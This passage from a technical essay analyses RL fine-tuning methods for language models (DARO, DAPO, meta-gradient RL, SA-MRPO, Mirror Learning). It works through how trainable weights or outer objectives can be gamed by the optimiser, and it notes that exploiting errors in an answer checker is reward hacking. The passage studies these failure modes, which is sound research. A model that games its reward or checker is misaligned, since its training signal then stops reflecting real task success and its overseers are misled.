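| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.1 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
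| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.4 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 49.0 |

DARO's average is 0.1 to 2.4 points higher in every row. The main results differ from those at step 300, where training ended, so they probably come from selected checkpoints. On the 7-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO scored 49.4, higher than DAPO, so DARO's lead over the best older method is 1.4 points, smaller than its lead over DAPO. Zhou and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds.

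The DARO paper attributes the gain to the trained weights because adding them is the only step from DAPO to DARO in its ablation. The ablation doesn't test the penalty, since no run leaves out the logarithm. The two methods with fixed weights in the comparison, Dr. GRPO and LIPO, also lack DAPO's filtering, so their results can't show whether the weights have to be trained. A run with DAPO's filtering and the weights fixed at DARO's final values would test this.

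A rough calculation from the published settings raises a further doubt. The weights had a learning rate of 0.001 under AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its typical recent size. A weight with a steady gradient therefore moves by about 0.001 per update, or at most about 0.6 over the 600 updates of a run. If the weights start at 1, a natural choice that the paper doesn't confirm, the derivative L − 1/w starts at −0.8 for a group with L = 0.2 and −1.2 for a group with L = −0.2. Both weights then rise at nearly the same speed and end at roughly 1.5, which leaves the first far below its optimum of 5 and the second far from runaway growth.

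If that is what happened, the weights differed by only a few per cent. Their shared rise would hardly have mattered either, because AdamW also rescales the policy's gradient. DARO would then have been almost the same algorithm as DAPO, and chance would be a likely explanation for much of the gain. However, an overview diagram in the paper shows the weights changing during training. A plot of the logged weights would settle this and also show whether any group's weight was growing without limit.

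### Training the weights on later return

Training the weights on a signal other than the surrogate removes the incentive to exploit the surrogate. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) developed this approach for the settings that define an agent's training target, mainly the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

In each round, the agent first uses the current setting to update its parameters on one sample of experience. The trainer then uses an outer objective J′ to score the updated agent on a later, independent sample, and moves the setting in the direction that would have raised the score. As with the sample weights discussed earlier, a setting can raise J′ only by changing the agent's behaviour.

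This works only if the outer objective has its own discount, which training can't change. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If training could change the outer discount, it could raise the score tenfold without changing the agent's behavior. If every reward were −1, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0 would improve the score from −100 to −1. Xu and colleagues therefore hold the outer discount at a reference value. Auxiliary weights must also be fixed in the outer objective, each at 1.

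Their agent played 57 Atari games, starting from positions that human players had reached. Its median score was 211.9% of human performance with a well-tuned fixed discount of 0.995. Adapting the discount raised it to 267.9%, and adapting a second setting as well raised it to 292.9%. With a reference value of 0.99 in the outer objective, adapting the discount alone gave only 233.2%. The agent's networks also needed the current discount as an input. Without it, the score fell to 183%, below the fixed baseline, presumably because the value network was still predicting returns under older discounts.

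Training can game the outer objective in turn. Xu and colleagues warn against using the same samples for the update and for the check, because the noise in the two becomes correlated. For auxiliary weights the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the outer objective is the equally weighted surrogate on the batch that trained the policy, and the policy takes one small step of size α. Then

∂J′/∂w_i = (α/N²) · [ ‖∇m_i‖² + Σ over j ≠ i of ∇m_j·∇m_i ]

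The first term in the brackets is the sample's agreement with itself, so it can't be negative. It raises the weight of every sample with a large gradient, even one whose advantage is pure noise. Using fresh samples removes this term and leaves only the sample's agreement with other evidence.

Fresh samples don't help if the outer objective depends on a value network with systematic errors, since a weight can raise the objective by steering the policy towards situations whose value the network overestimates. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) addresses this kind of bias by training a value function for the outer objective. When answers are either right or wrong, a trainer can use the measured success rate instead of the value network, but this requires more sampling. Errors in the answer checker would still distort the measured rate,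 and exploiting them is reward hacking.

### Setting weights by rule from measured rewards

Setting the weights by a fixed rule, based on measured rewards, takes less computation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* for models that train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, brevity and format. Their method, SA-MRPO, standardises each reward within its group of responses and multiplies the result by (1 − s)^g, where s is the reward's batch average, rescaled from 0 (the lowest possible value) to 1 (the highest), and g is a power the designer chooses. A reward that the model already earns on nearly every response therefore has less influence.

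This rule doesn't use the surrogate's value, so an optimiser can't raise the weights by following the surrogate. But the rule does change the training objective, sometimes drastically. Suppose the format reward is 90% of the way to its maximum and correctness is halfway. An incorrect but well-formatted response has a standardised advantage of +1.5 for format and −1 for correctness. With equal weights its total is +0.5, so training makes it more likely. With g = 1 the total is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35, so training makes it less likely. The paper derives the exact value of g at which the sign changes, which is about 0.25 in this example.

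The designers wanted that reversal, but it makes the log harder to interpret. Sorting samples by the sign of the final advantage would put this response among the failures without showing that the weights had moved it there. A developer should therefore record each reward separately, along with its weight.

SA-MRPO achieved higher correctness than GDPO, the equivalent method without the saturation rule, in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, although each configuration had only one training run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't protect a reward once the model has mastered it. They also point out that a reward far from its maximum may have little room to improve. If a faulty checker kept a reward from rising, the rule would keep giving it a large weight.

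*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a related method called CoDaPO. It gives each question a bounded value, computed from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, and uses that value both to weight updates and to choose questions for resampling. Because the value is bounded, training cannot inflate it without limit. But the confidence comes from the policy, so the trainer has to treat the value as a constant when computing gradients.

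### Which weighted objectives keep the improvement guarantee

Some changes to the surrogate are harmless in theory. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, prove that the return never falls, and eventually reaches the optimum, for any method that fits a certain template. In each round the new policy must maximise the following quantity, averaged over states:

(average advantage of the new policy's actions) − (drift)

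The advantages are those of the old policy, and the drift is a penalty for moving away from it. The drift must never be negative and must be zero at the old policy. Its gradient must also be zero there, so that the first small step follows the advantages alone. The average must give every state a positive weight that varies continuously with the old policy. A method may also restrict the search to a neighbourhood of the old policy, provided that the neighbourhood changes continuously with that policy and always contains every policy within some small distance of it.

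PPO meets these conditions. Its drift is the average gap between the unclipped and clipped terms, max(0, (r − clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε))·A), which is zero as long as every ratio stays inside the clipping range. An early variant of PPO, which used a KL penalty instead of clipping, does not meet them. It multiplied or divided the penalty's strength by a constant, depending on whether the last update had overshot a target. Kuba and colleagues point out that this makes the penalty discontinuous, and they give this as the reason for the variant's poor results. The version with a fixed penalty that Hsu and colleagues tested does meet the conditions.

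An auxiliary weight passes the test if it is positive and depends only on the state. For a language model that generates whole responses, this means one weight per prompt. Tripling a state's weight has the same effect as visiting that state three times as often, and the template allows any positive shares. If an optimiser trains such a weight, each round still can't lower the return, but the proof that training reaches the optimum no longer applies, because a trained weight depends on past batches and not just on the old policy.

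A weight that differs between responses to the same prompt generally fails. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each with a probability of 1/3 under the old policy, and exact advantages of +1.2, −0.2 and −1.0. If non-negative weights that sum to 3 are trained to maximise the surrogate, they move towards 3, 0 and 0. With ε = 0.2, every policy that gives the first answer a probability of at least 0.4 then maximises the weighted surrogate. One such policy, with probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, has a return 0.12 lower than the old policy's, because most of the second answer's probability has moved to the third answer, which is the worst. With equal weights, this policy would not maximise the surrogate, because the surrogate would fall as the third answer became more likely.

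The weights in λ-GRPO fail this test because they depend on the length of each response. DARO's weights come closer to passing, since all the responses to a prompt share one weight. But that weight depends on the pass rate among the sampled responses, so it depends on the prompt alone only when the groups are very large.

Failing the test removes a guarantee but doesn't prove that the return will fall. The return can also fall in practice after the test is passed, because the theorem depends on the idealised assumptions described earlier. Kuba and colleagues checked their result in three small games where those assumptions nearly hold, using one random seed per method.

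The template also allows learned objectives. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) uses the same framework and notes that the implementer must specify the form of the drift. A designer could instead learn that form during training, within limits that ensure the conditions hold. For example, PPO's drift still satisfies them when multiplied by any trainable factor c ≥ 0.

The training signal for c would still matter. The derivative of the surrogate with respect to c is minus the drift, and the drift is never negative, so an optimiser that trains c on the surrogate will lower it to zero, which removes the clip. The theorem still guarantees improvement at c = 0, but the unclipped objective did far worse than the clipped one in Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests. The trainer would instead need to train c on the outer objective of a meta-gradient method, and hold c at a fixed value when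 measuring the result.
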